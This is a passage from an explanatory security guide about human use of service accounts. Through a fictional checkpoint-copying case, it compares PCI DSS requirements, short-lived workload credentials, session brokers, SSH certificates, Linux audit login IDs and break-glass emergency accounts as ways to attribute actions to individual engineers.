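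Human use of non-human identities ranks last of the ten risks in the OWASP NHI Top 10. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) explains that the contributors scored each risk on how easily an attacker could exploit it, how much damage it could do, how common it is and how hard it is to detect. They used data from real breaches and their own experience. OWASP's *Ranking criteria* adds that the damage score assumes the worst case and the prevalence score ignores any protections in place. Tenth place therefore says little about the danger at a particular company. The contributors came from Astrix Security and four other security companies, some of which sell products for managing the risks on the list.

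### PCI DSS requirement 8.6.1

PCI DSS, the payment card standard, addresses a similar concern in requirement 8.6.1. According to WithPCI, this requirement was only a recommended practice until 31 March 2025 and has been mandatory since. PCI SSC's *Now is the time for organizations to adopt the future dated requirements* lists that date for 51 of the 64 new requirements in version 4 of the standard.

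The requirement applies the conditions for shared credentials in 8.2.2 to interactive use of system and application accounts. The company in the 03:10 case holds no card data, but ckpt-reader shows what each condition would demand in practice:

| Condition in 8.6.1 | What the company would do for ckpt-reader | What remains open to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents interactive use except in exceptional circumstances | Remove the sixteen engineers' permanent access | Whether a job that fails every week is exceptional |
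| It limits the use to the time those circumstances require | End Alice's access once she has fixed the fault, ideally by automatic expiry | How long a repair should take |
| It documents a business justification | Record which job failed and why her own account was not enough | How much detail to demand |
| Management explicitly approves the use | Have someone with authority approve her request | Who counts as management |
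| It confirms the individual's identity before granting access | Make her log in under her own name first | How strong the check should be |
| Every action is attributable to an individual | Log her name beside each read, or record her session | Whether a username is enough to identify her |

The final condition goes further than NIST's control IA-2(5), which concerns only the moment of access.

Assessors test 8.6.1 by examining the accounts and interviewing administrators. The test does not mention audit logs, but requirement 10.2.1.2 says that logs must capture any interactive use of application or system accounts. Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments, quotes that requirement in *PCI DSS Service Account Requirements* (2024) and advises companies to set up this logging first, because it will also capture use that nobody authorised. A ticket can then record the justification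 and the approval.

The scope of 8.6.1 depends on the meaning of interactive login. WithPCI's copy defines it as a person's ability to log in to the account "in the same manner as a normal user account". Read narrowly, this would exclude ckpt-reader, because nobody can sign in to a Google Cloud service account through a browser, and an engineer who uses its token from a shell may have logged in to the machine as herself. Schellman applies the requirement more broadly, whenever a person can use the service account to interact with the system. The broader reading better fits the requirement's stated objective that all interactive actions with these accounts are authorised and attributable to an individual person.

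Companies have an incentive to prefer the narrow reading of "interactive login" because, under requirement 8.6.2, they may not write a password into a script, configuration file or source code if people can use the account interactively. Schellman says companies may still keep credentials in a configuration file for accounts without interactive login. But if a company puts an account in this category only because it has no login screen, an engineer who can read the file can still copy the password and use the account.

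### Removing credentials that people can copy

A key file is the easiest credential to borrow, because it works from any computer and often has no expiry date. WithPCI reproduces PCI guidance that organisations should consider staff turnover and the number of people with access when deciding how to protect a service account's password. Both are hard to assess for a key file because nobody can count the copies.

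Google Cloud lets administrators forbid the creation of new keys across an organisation. The setting does not disable existing keys, so the company has to find and delete those, after checking which programs still need them. Engineers can then use the account only in other ways, such as through a token or a shell. Some programs outside the cloud may accept only a key, and every exception made for them creates another file that someone can copy.

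The company can replace keys with short-lived credentials that only a verified workload can obtain. For a pipeline, this usually works as follows:

1. The platform that runs the pipeline gives each job a signed statement of what it is, including which repository its code came from and which branch (a separate line of development within the repository).
2. The job sends this statement to the cloud provider.
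3. The provider checks the platform's signature and compares the statement with a rule that the company has set. The rule might accept only jobs from the main branch of the training repository.
4. If the statement satisfies the rule, the provider issues a token that expires after a limited time, such as an hour.

According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP recommends this arrangement for pipelines, using OpenID Connect, a standard for signed statements about identity. The company no longer has to store a long-lived secret. But if the rule accepts jobs from any branch, an engineer can create her own branch and obtain a token without anyone reviewing her code.

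Even with a strict rule, the provider verifies which job asked for the token but cannot tell whether a person is directing that job. Ordinary tokens work for anyone who copies them. In one hour, someone with a copied token and a 10-gigabit connection could copy seven 600 GB checkpoints. Some systems tie the token to a secret key that stays on the machine, which makes a copied token useless elsewhere. An engineer with enough control of the machine can still use both the token and the key.

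### Restricting logins and locations

WithPCI's copy of the standard advises organisations to disable interactive login for system accounts wherever possible. On Windows, an administrator can deny a service account the right to log on at the keyboard or through a remote desktop. On Linux, the administrator can replace the account's shell with a program that exits immediately. Either setting stops someone who has learned the password from logging in to that machine as the service account. But an administrator of the machine can still start a program under the account without logging in as it. Neither setting affects requests sent directly to a cloud service with the account's token.

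The standard also advises limiting the machines on which a system account can be used. A cloud storage service can enforce this by checking each request's network address, or the private network it came from, against a list. A copied key or token then fails on Alice's laptop and on an intruder's computer. The company has to keep the list up to date, because a new test cluster cannot read checkpoints until someone adds it. A cloud service acting for the pipeline may also send requests from addresses the company does not control, and an exception for these could allow more requests than intended.

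This restriction can help investigators even though it does not identify anyone. Suppose nine of the sixteen engineers can open a shell on the training machines, and the others have only a key or permission to request tokens. The evidence from Alice's laptop gave a probability of 0.5 that she made the copy, assuming an intruder was initially as likely as the other fifteen engineers combined. If the storage service accepts only the training machines, and the company can rule out an intruder on those machines, Alice is one of nine remaining candidates and the probability rises to 30/38, or about 0.79.

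To reduce the number further, the company can remove shell access from its production machines. Engineers build the machines without remote login, send error messages and measurements to a separate system, and replace a faulty machine instead of repairing it. This works well for a web server that is identical to a hundred others. It is harder for a training job that stalls after nine days on a thousand machines, because the cause may be visible only in the memory of the stalled programs, and restarting them would erase it. The company could collect this information with a diagnostic tool that accepts only a few fixed commands, since a tool that accepted any command would provide the same access as a shell. Whoever builds the machines can also restore remote login, so the company has to control changes to the build as well.

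### Reviewing changes and watching behaviour

Under a review rule, the software that stores the pipeline's code blocks each change until a second engineer approves it, and the pipeline runs only approved code. The rule covers the edited job that falls outside the definition of interactive use. It also leaves a record of who wrote the change and who approved it.

The reviewer may still miss something. A change of 2,000 lines gets less attention per line than a change of ten, and a harmless-looking line may read its instructions from a settings file that nobody reviews. An administrator may be able to skip the review in an emergency, and two engineers who collude can defeat it.

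Alerts can catch interactive use that the other measures did not prevent. A program usually behaves more regularly than a person, so the company can record which machines, files, operations and destinations are normal for ckpt-reader and alert someone when a request differs. A person at a keyboard may do things the pipeline rarely would, such as list a folder before opening a file, mistype a name, or pause for several minutes between commands.

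HALOCK's *How does PCI DSS 4.0.1 tackle service account vulnerabilities* notes that service accounts generate a lot of log data because they constantly start and stop processes. If a cluster's machines make 14.4 million reads a day and the software wrongly flags one read in 100,000, it would produce 144 false alerts a day. The company would do better to monitor only checkpoint reads, with a simple rule such as alerting on any copy to a destination outside an approved list. This rule would have caught the 03:10 copy, but the person on call would have had less than eight minutes to stop it. An alert also can't identify the person any better than the log entry that triggered it.

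The measures cover different routes to the account:

| Measure | Copied key file | Token requested from a laptop | Shell on a training machine | Edited pipeline job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No downloadable keys | Stops it, once old keys are gone | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tokens for verified workloads only | Stops it, if the company also removes keys | Stops it, if the company also removes engineers' permission to request tokens | No effect | No effect, if the job satisfies the rule |
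| No interactive logon | No effect | No effect | Stops only logins as the account itself | No effect |
| Expected machines only | Stops use elsewhere | Stops use elsewhere | No effect | No effect |
| No shell in production | No effect | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Review of changes | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the reviewer notices |
| Alerts | May detect it | May detect it | May detect it | May detect it if the job behaves unusually |

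### The case for a total ban

Some organisations want no exceptions at all. NHIMG, which publishes guidance and runs a course on machine identities, takes the position that these accounts are "for non-human use only". The argument for such a ban has four premises:

1. When a person uses a workload's credentials, the log does not show who it was, or even that it was a person.
2. The company's safeguards for people, such as second factors, access reviews and the removal of leavers, work through personal accounts and do not cover these sessions.
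3. Engineers can do all their legitimate work through personal accounts with suitable permissions.
4. Permitted interactive use hides forbidden interactive use.

If all four are true, the company loses nothing it needs by banning interactive use and gains a log that is easier to interpret.

NHIMG makes the first two points itself. The last premise separates a total ban from PCI DSS, which allows exceptions. Suppose engineers use ckpt-reader by hand 20 times a week for good reasons, and a thief does so once a year. Only about one in 1,000 of these sessions is a theft, so the person on call will soon learn to ignore alerts about them. If engineers never used the account by hand, every such alert would be worth investigating.

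### Faults that appear only under the workload's identity

The easiest objection is that personal accounts are not always enough, because some faults do not appear when an engineer tests under her own account. If ckpt-reader lacks a permission that Alice has, her test succeeds while the job keeps failing.

Defenders of a ban can reply that she does not need to act as the account to investigate this. Cloud providers offer tools that show whether a given account has a given permission. For faults these tools miss, such as a blocked network connection or a token that expires too early, she can submit a diagnostic job. The job runs approved code under ckpt-reader, attempts the read and reports the result, and the company records that she submitted it.

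This reply covers most cases, but it makes some of them slow. If each diagnostic job takes ten minutes to start, a dozen attempts take two hours, compared with a few minutes in a shell. The company could create a second account with the same permissions on a bucket of dummy checkpoints, where mistakes would do little harm, and let engineers use this account freely under their own names. But the second account might not reproduce a fault that comes from the original account's settings, so a few cases would still justify an exception.

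In *The OWASP NHI top 10*, Glazer (2025) makes a broader version of this objection. Glazer, an executive at SGNL, which sells access-control software, writes that OWASP's entry on human use of machine identities "feels less like a risk and more like an opinion". He accepts that machine identities differ from human ones in their logging and attribution. But he argues that large organisations rely on machine identities for administrative work and that sometimes nothing else is practical, so he wonders whether the entry blames the victims.

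Glazer is right that the engineers are often not at fault. An old application may have only one administrator account, in which case telling them to use personal accounts is useless. Using the shared account is still risky, though, and Glazer concedes the difference in logging that creates the risk. The company can put a session broker in front of such an account to check each person's identity before opening a session.

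### Impersonation that records the caller

A total ban would also forbid interactive use that the log can trace to a person. For example, when Alice uses a short-lived Google Cloud token to act as a service account, the log generally records her email address beside the account's.

The other premises also weaken. Alice has to log in to her own account before she can request the token, so her second factor still protects the session, and the company can remove her permission when she leaves. The company can set alerts to treat her named session as expected if it matches an approved request, and to focus on sessions without a name. Banning this route might even make attribution worse, because an engineer fixing an urgent fault may open a shell instead, where her actions would look the same as the program's in the log.

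Supporters of a ban have three replies. The token may give Alice more access than her job requires, even if the log contains her name. Some services and settings do not record the caller, so the company would have to test each one. And a dishonest engineer will avoid the route that records her name if another is available.

The reply about dishonest engineers is the strongest, but it only supports closing the unrecorded routes. Narrower permissions and an expiry time would address the concern about excess access. On systems that reliably record the caller, a company can therefore forbid unrecorded interactive use and allow recorded use for approved purposes. The case for banning interactive use is much stronger on systems that cannot record the caller.

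### Acting through the workload's code

The most serious objection to banning interactive use is that an engineer can still add a pipeline step that copies a checkpoint. The log would correctly show that the pipeline made the copy, and investigators who trusted the ban might conclude that no person was involved.

The best reply is to keep a record for each job of who wrote its latest change, who approved that change and who submitted the job. The scheduler, the program that starts jobs on the cluster, could store an entry like this fictional one:

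```
run:           8841
account:       ckpt-reader
machine:       gpu-12
time:          02:55 to 03:40
code version:  4f2a9c
changed by:    ben
approved by:   carol
submitted by:  alice
```

If the storage log shows that the 03:10 request came from gpu-12, and run 8841 was the only job on that machine at the time, investigators can connect the copy to the run. They can then check whether code version 4f2a9c contains the command. If several jobs share a machine, the match is ambiguous unless the scheduler gives each run its own label and the storage service logs that label. The scheduler has to write this record itself, somewhere the job cannot alter, because code that copies a checkpoint without permission could also supply a false name.

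The three names record different roles. Ben wrote the change, Carol approved it, and Alice decided when to run the job. Alice may not have known that Ben had changed anything, and Carol may have reviewed the change in a hurry. She would be accountable for a careless approval, but not for theft. Nobody submits a job that runs on a timer, so the scheduler should record who last changed its schedule. Each name also identifies only a login, so someone else may have made the change using Ben's stolen login.

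Recording the submitted settings matters as well as recording the code. If the job accepts a destination when it starts, Alice can choose where the checkpoint goes even if the approved code is harmless. The company can restrict the job to approved destinations or require a second person to approve the settings for each run.

An intruder may instead have planted the command in a package that the job downloads, in which case none of the three chose the copy. If the scheduler records the exact version of every package, investigators can find the one that contained the command. They would then need to find out who published that version and who added it to the pipeline.

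## Session brokers and named access to shared accounts

A scheduler's records help identify people who act through the pipeline's code. When an engineer has to use ckpt-reader by hand, the company can require her to go through a session broker, a gateway that checks who she is, opens a session on the shared account and records it. In most designs, she never learns the account's password or key.

### A brokered session, step by step

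Suppose Alice needs ckpt-reader to find out why a training job has stalled.

1. Alice signs in to the broker under her own name, with her second factor.
2. She asks for a session on ckpt-reader and gives a reason, such as "run 8841 has stalled". A colleague approves the request.
3. The broker fetches or creates a credential for ckpt-reader and uses it to open the session.
4. The broker records who opened the session and when, and often the commands and output as well.
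5. The broker closes the session when Alice finishes or her time runs out.
6. The broker changes the credential, or lets it expire, so that any copy she made stops working.

The first step is the check that NIST's control IA-2(5) requires before anyone uses a shared account. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* includes that control in its Class C and Class D baselines. Few products perform all six steps in this form. Products differ most in the third step, because some give Alice the credential.

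### Password vaults with check-out

The software company HashiCorp makes a password vault called Vault. According to its *LDAP secrets engine overview*, administrators can put service accounts from a company directory into a library, from which people and programs check them out. Vault changes an account's password when the borrower returns the account or the lending period ends. While the account is checked out, Vault stores an identifier for the borrower and the token the borrower used with Vault, as the code in HashiCorp's *vault-plugin-secrets-openldap* shows.

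Alice receives the password itself, so the vault's records show that she had it from 02:50 to 03:25, but not what she did with it. She could have read it out to Ben over the phone.

HashiCorp's *Vault LDAP secret engine Check In Check Out under the hood* explains that the first borrower receives the password the account already had. Anyone else who knew that password can still use it until Vault first changes it, so the company should change it before adding the account to the library.

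Returning an account early can also cause the next borrower to lose access. Suppose the lending period is two hours, and Alice borrows the account at 01:00 and returns it at 01:30. Vault changes the password, and Ben borrows the account at 01:40. At 03:00 Alice's original lending period ends and Vault changes the password again, so Ben's password stops working. HashiCorp advises waiting until the earlier period ends before checking the account out again. An engineer who loses access this way in the middle of a repair may start looking for a key file that always works.

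### Proxies that insert the credential

A proxy passes traffic between Alice's computer and the machine she wants to use. It can log in to that machine for her, so she never sees the password. HashiCorp's *Dynamic credentials* calls this "credential injection" and contrasts it with "credential brokering", in which the user receives the credential. A product described as a "broker" may therefore give Alice the password. If it does, the company can limit the damage by creating a new credential for each session and revoking it at the end, which HashiCorp's *Credential management* compares to a one-time password.

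A proxy can record what Alice types and what appears on her screen only if it can read the traffic. AWS's Session Manager service opens sessions on a customer's machines, including through SSH (Secure Shell), the usual program for opening a command line on another machine. According to AWS's *Session Manager logging*, the service cannot log the content of sessions that use SSH or port forwarding, because the data is encrypted and Session Manager only carries it. A company could therefore require everyone to use a broker and still have no recording of the session it needs.

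Hiding one credential does not hide the others. If the proxy gives Alice a shell on a training machine with the ckpt-reader account attached, she can still request that account's token unless the company blocks her session from reaching the service that supplies it.

### SSH certificates with a person's name

The third design has no shared secret. Alice has her own pair of keys, one private and one public. A certificate authority, a server whose signature the company's machines trust, signs a short document that contains her public key and lists the accounts she may use. Those machines then let her log in to a shared account with her own key.

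OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, defines the contents of these certificates. They include:

- a key ID, which is free text that the certificate authority fills in so that log entries can identify the holder
- an optional serial number
- a list of "principals", usually the names of the accounts that the holder may log in to
- the times between which the certificate is valid.

If ckpt-reader were a Linux account on the training machines, Alice's login might produce this entry:

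```
Accepted publickey for ckpt-reader from 10.0.2.8 port 50112 ssh2:
ECDSA-CERT ID alice (serial 4107) ...
```

The log entry names both the shared account and Alice, the person using it. When Alice leaves the team, nobody else needs a new key, as with the individual certificates in Lampson and colleagues' 1992 system.

*Scalable and secure access with SSH*, a post by Facebook (now Meta) whose sample certificate dates from January 2016, describes this design at a company with thousands of servers and thousands of engineers. The account engineers used most was root, the Linux administrator account, which can do almost anything on a machine. The standard Linux login history listed only root, so it couldn't show which engineer had logged in. But the SSH log contained the certificate's ID, and Facebook collected those logs centrally in real time, so it could tell who had logged in where.

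Facebook's engineers had to connect to these servers through an intermediate machine called a bastion host. They signed in to it with two-factor authentication, and software there requested a certificate for them. Facebook kept the certificates and private keys off employees' laptops because it could not control everything that ran there. It also divided its servers into zones, so a certificate for the web servers would not give access to a database server.

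The post's example certificate lasts a week, but Facebook suggests considering a much shorter period, such as 24 hours, if a program issues the certificates. The certificate authority has to fill in the ID correctly, because a certificate with the ID "temp" would give Alice the same access without identifying her to investigators.

OpenSSH has since corrected some of its rules for matching certificates to accounts. Before version 10.3, a certificate issued by mistake with an empty list of principals could work for any user whose personal settings trusted the certificate authority. OpenSSH (2026) now treats an empty list as matching nobody. The flaw did not affect authorities trusted through a machine's main SSH configuration, the method in Facebook's post. *SSH Certificate Format* (2025), an IETF draft that may become a formal internet standard, keeps a readable identifier in the certificate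 for use in logs.

An SSH login entry does not list the commands Alice ran afterwards, so the company needs a recording or the machine's own audit log to see them. A certificate can instead restrict her to one fixed command, which is a simple version of the next design.

### Tools that run only approved commands

Google's engineers administer its systems mostly by typing commands, some of which can shut down a server. Google described its Tool Proxy, which runs such commands for them, in a 2020 book on security and reliability. In the book's example, an engineer wants to stop a job on Borg, the system that runs Google's programs across its machines:

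1. The engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name and address in front of it.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. The proxy waits for someone in a second group, the administrators' leads, to approve this command.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output to the engineer.

The engineer never receives a shell or a credential for the server. The log records the caller, the command and the checks, which is better evidence than a record that someone had a shell open for half an hour. For ckpt-reader, a similar tool might let any of the sixteen engineers list the checkpoints or test whether the account can read one, but require approval for each copy.

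The Tool Proxy was part of Zero Touch Prod, a project that required all changes to Google's live systems to go through automation, software checks or an audited emergency route. Google estimated that the project could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it had evaluated. That estimate concerns accidents and doesn't measure how well logged actions could be traced to a person.

By June 2024 Google had removed shell access to its production machines for most staff, according to Google (2024). For teams with predictable needs, Google prefers a small set of fixed operations. Other teams can propose almost any command, but a second person has to approve it before it runs. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a shell with a colleague's approval, and Google records the whole session.

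Google also changed how people use production roles, which are identities for running programs and so resemble service accounts. Members of a role can run code with its authority. Under the newer system, an eligible engineer has to request temporary membership, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Membership typically lasts less than a day. Google was still extending these controls in 2024, and not every service had them.

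| Design | What Alice holds | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Vault with check-out | The shared password | Who borrowed the account and when |
| Proxy that inserts the credential | No credential for the login, though she may be able to get others from inside the session | Who opened the session and when, plus commands and output if the proxy can read them |
| SSH certificate | Her own key and certificate, or access to them on a bastion host | Her certificate's ID and serial number at login |
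| Approved commands only | No credential for the shared account | The caller, each command and any approval |

For routine work on ckpt-reader, the last design gives the best evidence and the least opportunity for misuse. It also takes the most work to build, because somebody has to decide what each tool may do. A proxy or SSH certificates would suit work on faults nobody predicted.

### The Linux audit login identifier

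Linux has a built-in way to track a person who switches accounts. Every Linux account has a number, and root's is 0. When Alice logs in to a machine as herself, Linux can store her number a second time as the login identifier. Each program she starts inherits this identifier, even after she switches to root.

*Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* shows this on a real machine. In that 2016 walk-through, *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation*, a user with the number 1000 switches to root with the sudo command. The account number changes to 0 but the login identifier is still 1000, and it stays the same when the user starts another shell. If Alice did this before copying a file, part of the audit entry might look like this:

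```
type=SYSCALL ... auid=1000 uid=0 ses=7 exe="/usr/bin/cp"
```

The auid field is the login identifier, so investigators can see that the command run as root came from Alice's login. Grubb (2017) explains in *Re: RFC(v2): Audit Kernel Container IDs* that Linux developers added the ses field, a session number, to trace actions to a particular login when a user was logged in more than once.

The identifier depends on correct setup. The module that sets it should be used only at entry points, such as the SSH server and the program that runs scheduled jobs (Linux-PAM, *pam_loginuid*, 2023). If an administrator also adds the module to sudo, the identifier changes to the new account's number just when it is most needed. If the administrator leaves the module out of the entry point, the identifier stays unset and appears in the log as 4294967295. In *Linux Audit Framework question* (Grubb, 2012),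 a user who could not tell who had changed a file's permissions as root had this number in his log.

The login identifier records the account that someone logged in to, which may not be personal. If Alice and Ben each use an SSH certificate to log in directly as root, both get the login identifier 0. Facebook's design therefore needs the certificate ID from the SSH log to identify the person. The login identifier is most useful where engineers first log in under their own names. Even then, it doesn't carry over to a program that is already running. If Alice asks a background service to start a container (an isolated set of programs), the container inherits the service's identifier instead of hers.

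Someone with enough privileges on the machine can change the identifier. According to the Linux kernel's *Audit Login UID* (2005), any process may set it while it is unset, but only a process with a special audit privilege may change it afterwards, and only if an administrator hasn't locked it. *RHEL-09-654270*, a security rule for Red Hat's version of Linux, requires the lock.

Linux developers have disagreed about how much the lock strengthens the log as evidence. In a 2013 exchange, Steve Grubb, who wrote the module, argued that a locked identifier was tamper-proof and would stand up better in court. Without the lock, he said, a privileged program could act in another user's name, although the log would record the change unless someone filtered or erased the entry. Paris (2013), in *[PATCH 7/7] audit* replied that anyone with the audit privilege could switch auditing off. Paris pointed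 out that an administrator who locked the audit settings to prevent this could lock the identifier at the same time.

Paris also explained why some administrators leave it unlocked. If they manually start a container that has its own SSH server, the server inherits their identifier. With the lock on, the server cannot assign a new one, so nobody can log in to the container.

Each was right about part of the problem. The lock prevents anyone from putting Ben's number on Alice's actions, but it does not guarantee that the log is complete.

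### Two engineers in overlapping sessions

Suppose the company puts a broker in front of ckpt-reader, and its register for the night of the copy contains two sessions:

| Session | Person | Opened | Closed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-771 | Alice | 02:50 | 03:25 | Job stalled |
| b-772 | Ben | 03:05 | 03:40 | Test cannot read a file |

At first the broker uses the same key for everyone, so the storage log's 03:10 entry would show the same account name, ckpt-reader, and the same key identifier for either engineer. If nobody else could have reached the account, the register narrows the candidates from sixteen to two. Both were connected to the broker at 03:10, so the laptop evidence cannot distinguish them, and each has a one-half probability of being responsible for the entry.

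Investigators could blame the wrong person if they used session times to attribute the entries outside the overlap, giving Alice those before 03:05 and Ben those after 03:25. Suppose Alice started a script at 03:20 that waited ten minutes and then copied another checkpoint. The copy would happen at 03:30, when only Ben had a session open, and the investigators would blame him.

Recordings might help. If Alice's recording contains the copy command at 03:10 and Ben's shows him reading an error message, the investigators have good evidence against her. If both engineers ran scripts, the recordings may contain only the scripts' names. Someone would then have to find the versions of the scripts that ran that night.

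The machine's own logs contain identifiers that would separate the two sessions, but the storage service receives none of them. Alice's certificate serial number is in the SSH log, and her login identifier and Linux session number are in the audit log. Investigators could try to match those logs to the storage log by time, but this fails if both engineers were reading checkpoints in the same few seconds.

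The identifier that has to reach the storage log is one that belongs to a single brokered session. The broker can arrange this by requesting a separate short-lived credential for each session and attaching the session number to it. If ckpt-reader were an AWS role, the broker could use the session number as the role session name and put the engineer's username in the source identity, the label that stays with an AWS session. The entry for the copy might then contain this:

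```
"eventTime": "03:10:12",
"eventName": "GetObject",
"userIdentity": {
  "arn": ".../assumed-role/ckpt-reader/b-771",
  "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "alice" }
}
```

The investigators can now attribute the copy to session b-771. They can also correctly trace the delayed copy at 03:30 if Alice's credential was still valid, because the label belongs to the credential and does not depend on which sessions were open.

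The username is enough to tell Alice from Ben, but Alice could have two sessions open at once, such as one for the stalled job and one that she opened with a false reason. Each session has its own approval, so investigators need the session number to tell which one she used.

On Google Cloud, if the broker requests every token under its own identity, it will appear beside ckpt-reader in the log entries for both engineers. To tell the engineers apart, it would have to request Alice's token under her identity or keep a separate service account for each session. On Azure, the broker could store the hash of each session's token and compare it with the tokenHash in the storage log.

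Brokered sessions can be traced to a person only if engineers cannot choose the session label or get another credential. The company must let only the broker assume the role. Otherwise, Ben could assume it himself and call his session b-771. If both engineers have root on the same machine, Ben may be able to copy Alice's credential from its memory, so they should work on separate machines. A log entry without a session number should then mean that the pipeline made the request or that someone bypassed the broker.

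### Objections to session brokers

**The broker is a single point of failure.** If it breaks at 03:10, nobody can use ckpt-reader to repair a stalled job. Google acknowledges this problem with its own proxies, so it runs several copies, requires every system they depend on to meet a reliability target, and keeps emergency contacts for the teams that operate those systems. SSH certificates depend less on a central service because each machine checks the signature itself. An engineer who already has a valid certificate can log in while the certificate authority is down, if she can still reach the machine. The company also needs an emergency account that works without the broker.

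A broker is a valuable target because an intruder who takes it over may be able to use every account behind it. Short-lived credentials help by leaving fewer lasting secrets to steal, but an intruder who stays in the broker can keep requesting new ones. Google says its proxy does not itself give high privileges, because it forwards the engineer's identity and runs no request under a role of its own. The protection this gives depends on whether the server relies on the name the proxy supplies or requires the engineer's own signature on the command.

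A stolen signing key would be as serious in the certificate design, because the thief could issue a certificate with the ID "ben". Facebook advises companies to record every certificate they issue. Investigators could then notice a certificate whose serial number is missing from the record or belongs to someone else. This check would not work if the thief also controlled the server that keeps the record.

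A session broker's administrator could delete a session or change the name on it, and would be a natural suspect if one of the broker's credentials was used in a theft. The broker should therefore send each record immediately to a system that its administrators cannot edit. A second log from another source also helps. Google logs attempts to use SSH both on the target machine and at a central proxy, so someone who wanted to hide an attempt would have to alter both logs. In the 03:10 case, if an administrator removed session b-771 from the broker's register, the storage log would still contain it, and the mismatch would be evidence of tampering.

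**Direct routes may remain open.** A broker records nothing about an engineer who logs in directly with an old key. *Managing SSH Access Without Managing SSH Keys* (Sheridan, 2017) quotes a NIST warning that many organisations do not know how many SSH keys give access to their systems, or who has copies. Google configured its servers to refuse administrative connections that bypass its proxy, except in emergencies, and Facebook used firewalls to block direct connections. The company in the 03:10 case would also have to delete ckpt-reader's old key file and remove the engineers' permission to request tokens. It could then search the storage log regularly for requests that belong to neither a brokered session nor a known pipeline run. Otherwise, the broker may mislead investigators, who will look for the culprit among the people who used it.

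Session recordings can be useful even if nobody watches them until after an incident, like a shop's camera footage. If engineers use ckpt-reader by hand 20 times a week, for half an hour each time, someone would need ten hours a week to watch every recording. Few companies would pay for that, and the viewer would soon lose concentration. The company can also choose which sessions to review, such as those in which someone copied a checkpoint to a new destination.

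Google does both kinds of checking. For its most critical services, people need special access so rarely that a security team reviews every grant. Google also feeds commands from SSH sessions into software that looks for malicious behaviour, but it admits that this detection is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation". Someone who knows about the recording can put the important command inside a script with a dull name. This is a good reason to give engineers a few fixed operations for routine work and keep recorded shells for unusual faults. Reviewers will then have fewer recordings and more reason to look at each one.

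## Emergency accounts and accountability during outages

A session broker can show who is using a shared account only while the broker is running. If the broker or the company's sign-in system fails, engineers need another way in. A break-glass account is an emergency account that the company keeps for when normal access fails. The name comes from fire alarms that tell people to break the glass in an emergency.

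### Emergency permissions and emergency accounts

"Break glass" is also used more loosely to mean giving an engineer extra permissions on her own account. Britain's Ministry of Justice, for example, uses it for raising someone's privileges outside the normal process. If Alice receives emergency permission to read the checkpoints, the log entries still contain her name. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends temporary permissions of this kind for most incidents. AWS's *Break glass access* says a company can set up groups with suitable permissions in advance, then add a person to one through an urgent request.

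Extra permissions are useless if Alice cannot log in or nobody can grant them. A break-glass account may then be the only way in, for example in these situations:

- The sign-in system is down, or the cloud provider no longer accepts it because a certificate has expired.
- The mobile phone network has failed, and administrators cannot receive the calls or messages they use as a second factor.
- Every administrator needs approval before using an administrator's role, but nobody is left who can approve.
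- The session broker has failed, and the company has closed every other route to the account.
- The network that carries the sign-in system or the broker has failed. An emergency account on the machine itself may still work, but someone has to reach that machine through a separate connection or in person.

### Identifying people when the usual systems have failed

Any system that identifies an employee can also lock them out when it fails, so an emergency account must not depend on the systems that normally connect actions to people. Google Cloud exempts its emergency users from single sign-on (one company login for many services) and from the company's process for staff who join, move or leave. Microsoft tells organisations to exclude these accounts from any sign-in rule that could block them and to permanently assign them the highly privileged Global Administrator role. The resulting account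 is very powerful but has fewer automatic checks than an employee's own account.

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) objects to permanent permissions for emergencies because attackers can exploit them. It proposes break-glass accounts that can only request temporary access, which several people must approve. Someone who stole the credentials would still need those approvals. But if the approval system has failed, these accounts are useless. A company could use them whenever the approval system works, and keep a few accounts with permanent permissions for when it does not.

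Another option is to let everyone in when the sign-in system cannot check them, which engineers call failing open. Google warns that an attacker could then cause an outage, for example by flooding a network link, and use credentials that the company had already revoked.

A better option is to give important staff a second way to log in under their own names. Google Cloud suggests creating separate credentials for them in advance or keeping a backup sign-in system for everyone. Either way, Alice's name would still appear in the log. The backup system needs an up-to-date list of staff, and Google Cloud warns that it may be less secure than the main one. The backup can also fail, so the company still needs a last resort.

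AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* describes giving each emergency administrator a separate user, so that the audit log shows who signed in. If several administrators instead share the root user, the login with full access to an AWS account, investigators must check the password vault's log to find out who took out the password. Separate users require administrators to manage more long-lived passwords and devices.

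Microsoft advises against tying emergency accounts to individuals, but offers individual accounts as an alternative that improves accountability and lets administrators work remotely. A shared account can still be used when a particular administrator is unreachable, such as on a plane. An organization could give two administrators their own emergency accounts and keep the credentials for one shared account in a safe.

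### How many accounts, and how they authenticate

All three large cloud providers advise keeping at least two emergency accounts, because a lost password or broken device could make a single account unusable.

| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | At least two | At least two | Two to five for each Cloud Identity or Google Workspace account |
| Authentication | Passkey (preferred) or certificate | Password and a hardware device | Password and a FIDO security key |
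| Who the account belongs to | Nobody in particular, or one administrator each | One administrator each, or a shared root user | Nobody in particular |
| Storage | Fireproof safes in separate places | Password and device often with different people, or a vault for a root password | Physical vaults, with the password and keys in different places |

FIDO is a standard for logging in with a secret key that stays on a device. A passkey uses the same technology in place of a password. A fake login page cannot collect the key because the device never sends it.

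Companies used to exempt an emergency account from multi-factor authentication in case the second factor failed. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* still advises this for at least one account. But according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Microsoft's mandatory multi-factor rule also covers emergency accounts when they sign in to its main administration portals. Excluding an account from the organisation's own sign-in rules does not exempt it from this one. Companies should follow Microsoft's main guidance, which accepts either a passkey or a certificate and recommends using a different method from the one administrators normally use, so that a single fault does not disable both.

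### What each safeguard can prove

Keeping few emergency accounts makes each use easy to notice, but many people may still be able to use each account. Ten people may know the combination of the safe that holds the credentials, for example. Microsoft tells organisations to review the list of authorised people regularly and to change the combination when someone with access leaves.

Signing in with a hardware key is evidence that someone had the key at that moment, although an intruder could still take over the session afterwards. Investigators can ask which key had left its safe. This is easier if each account has its own keys, which Google Cloud prefers to one set for all accounts.

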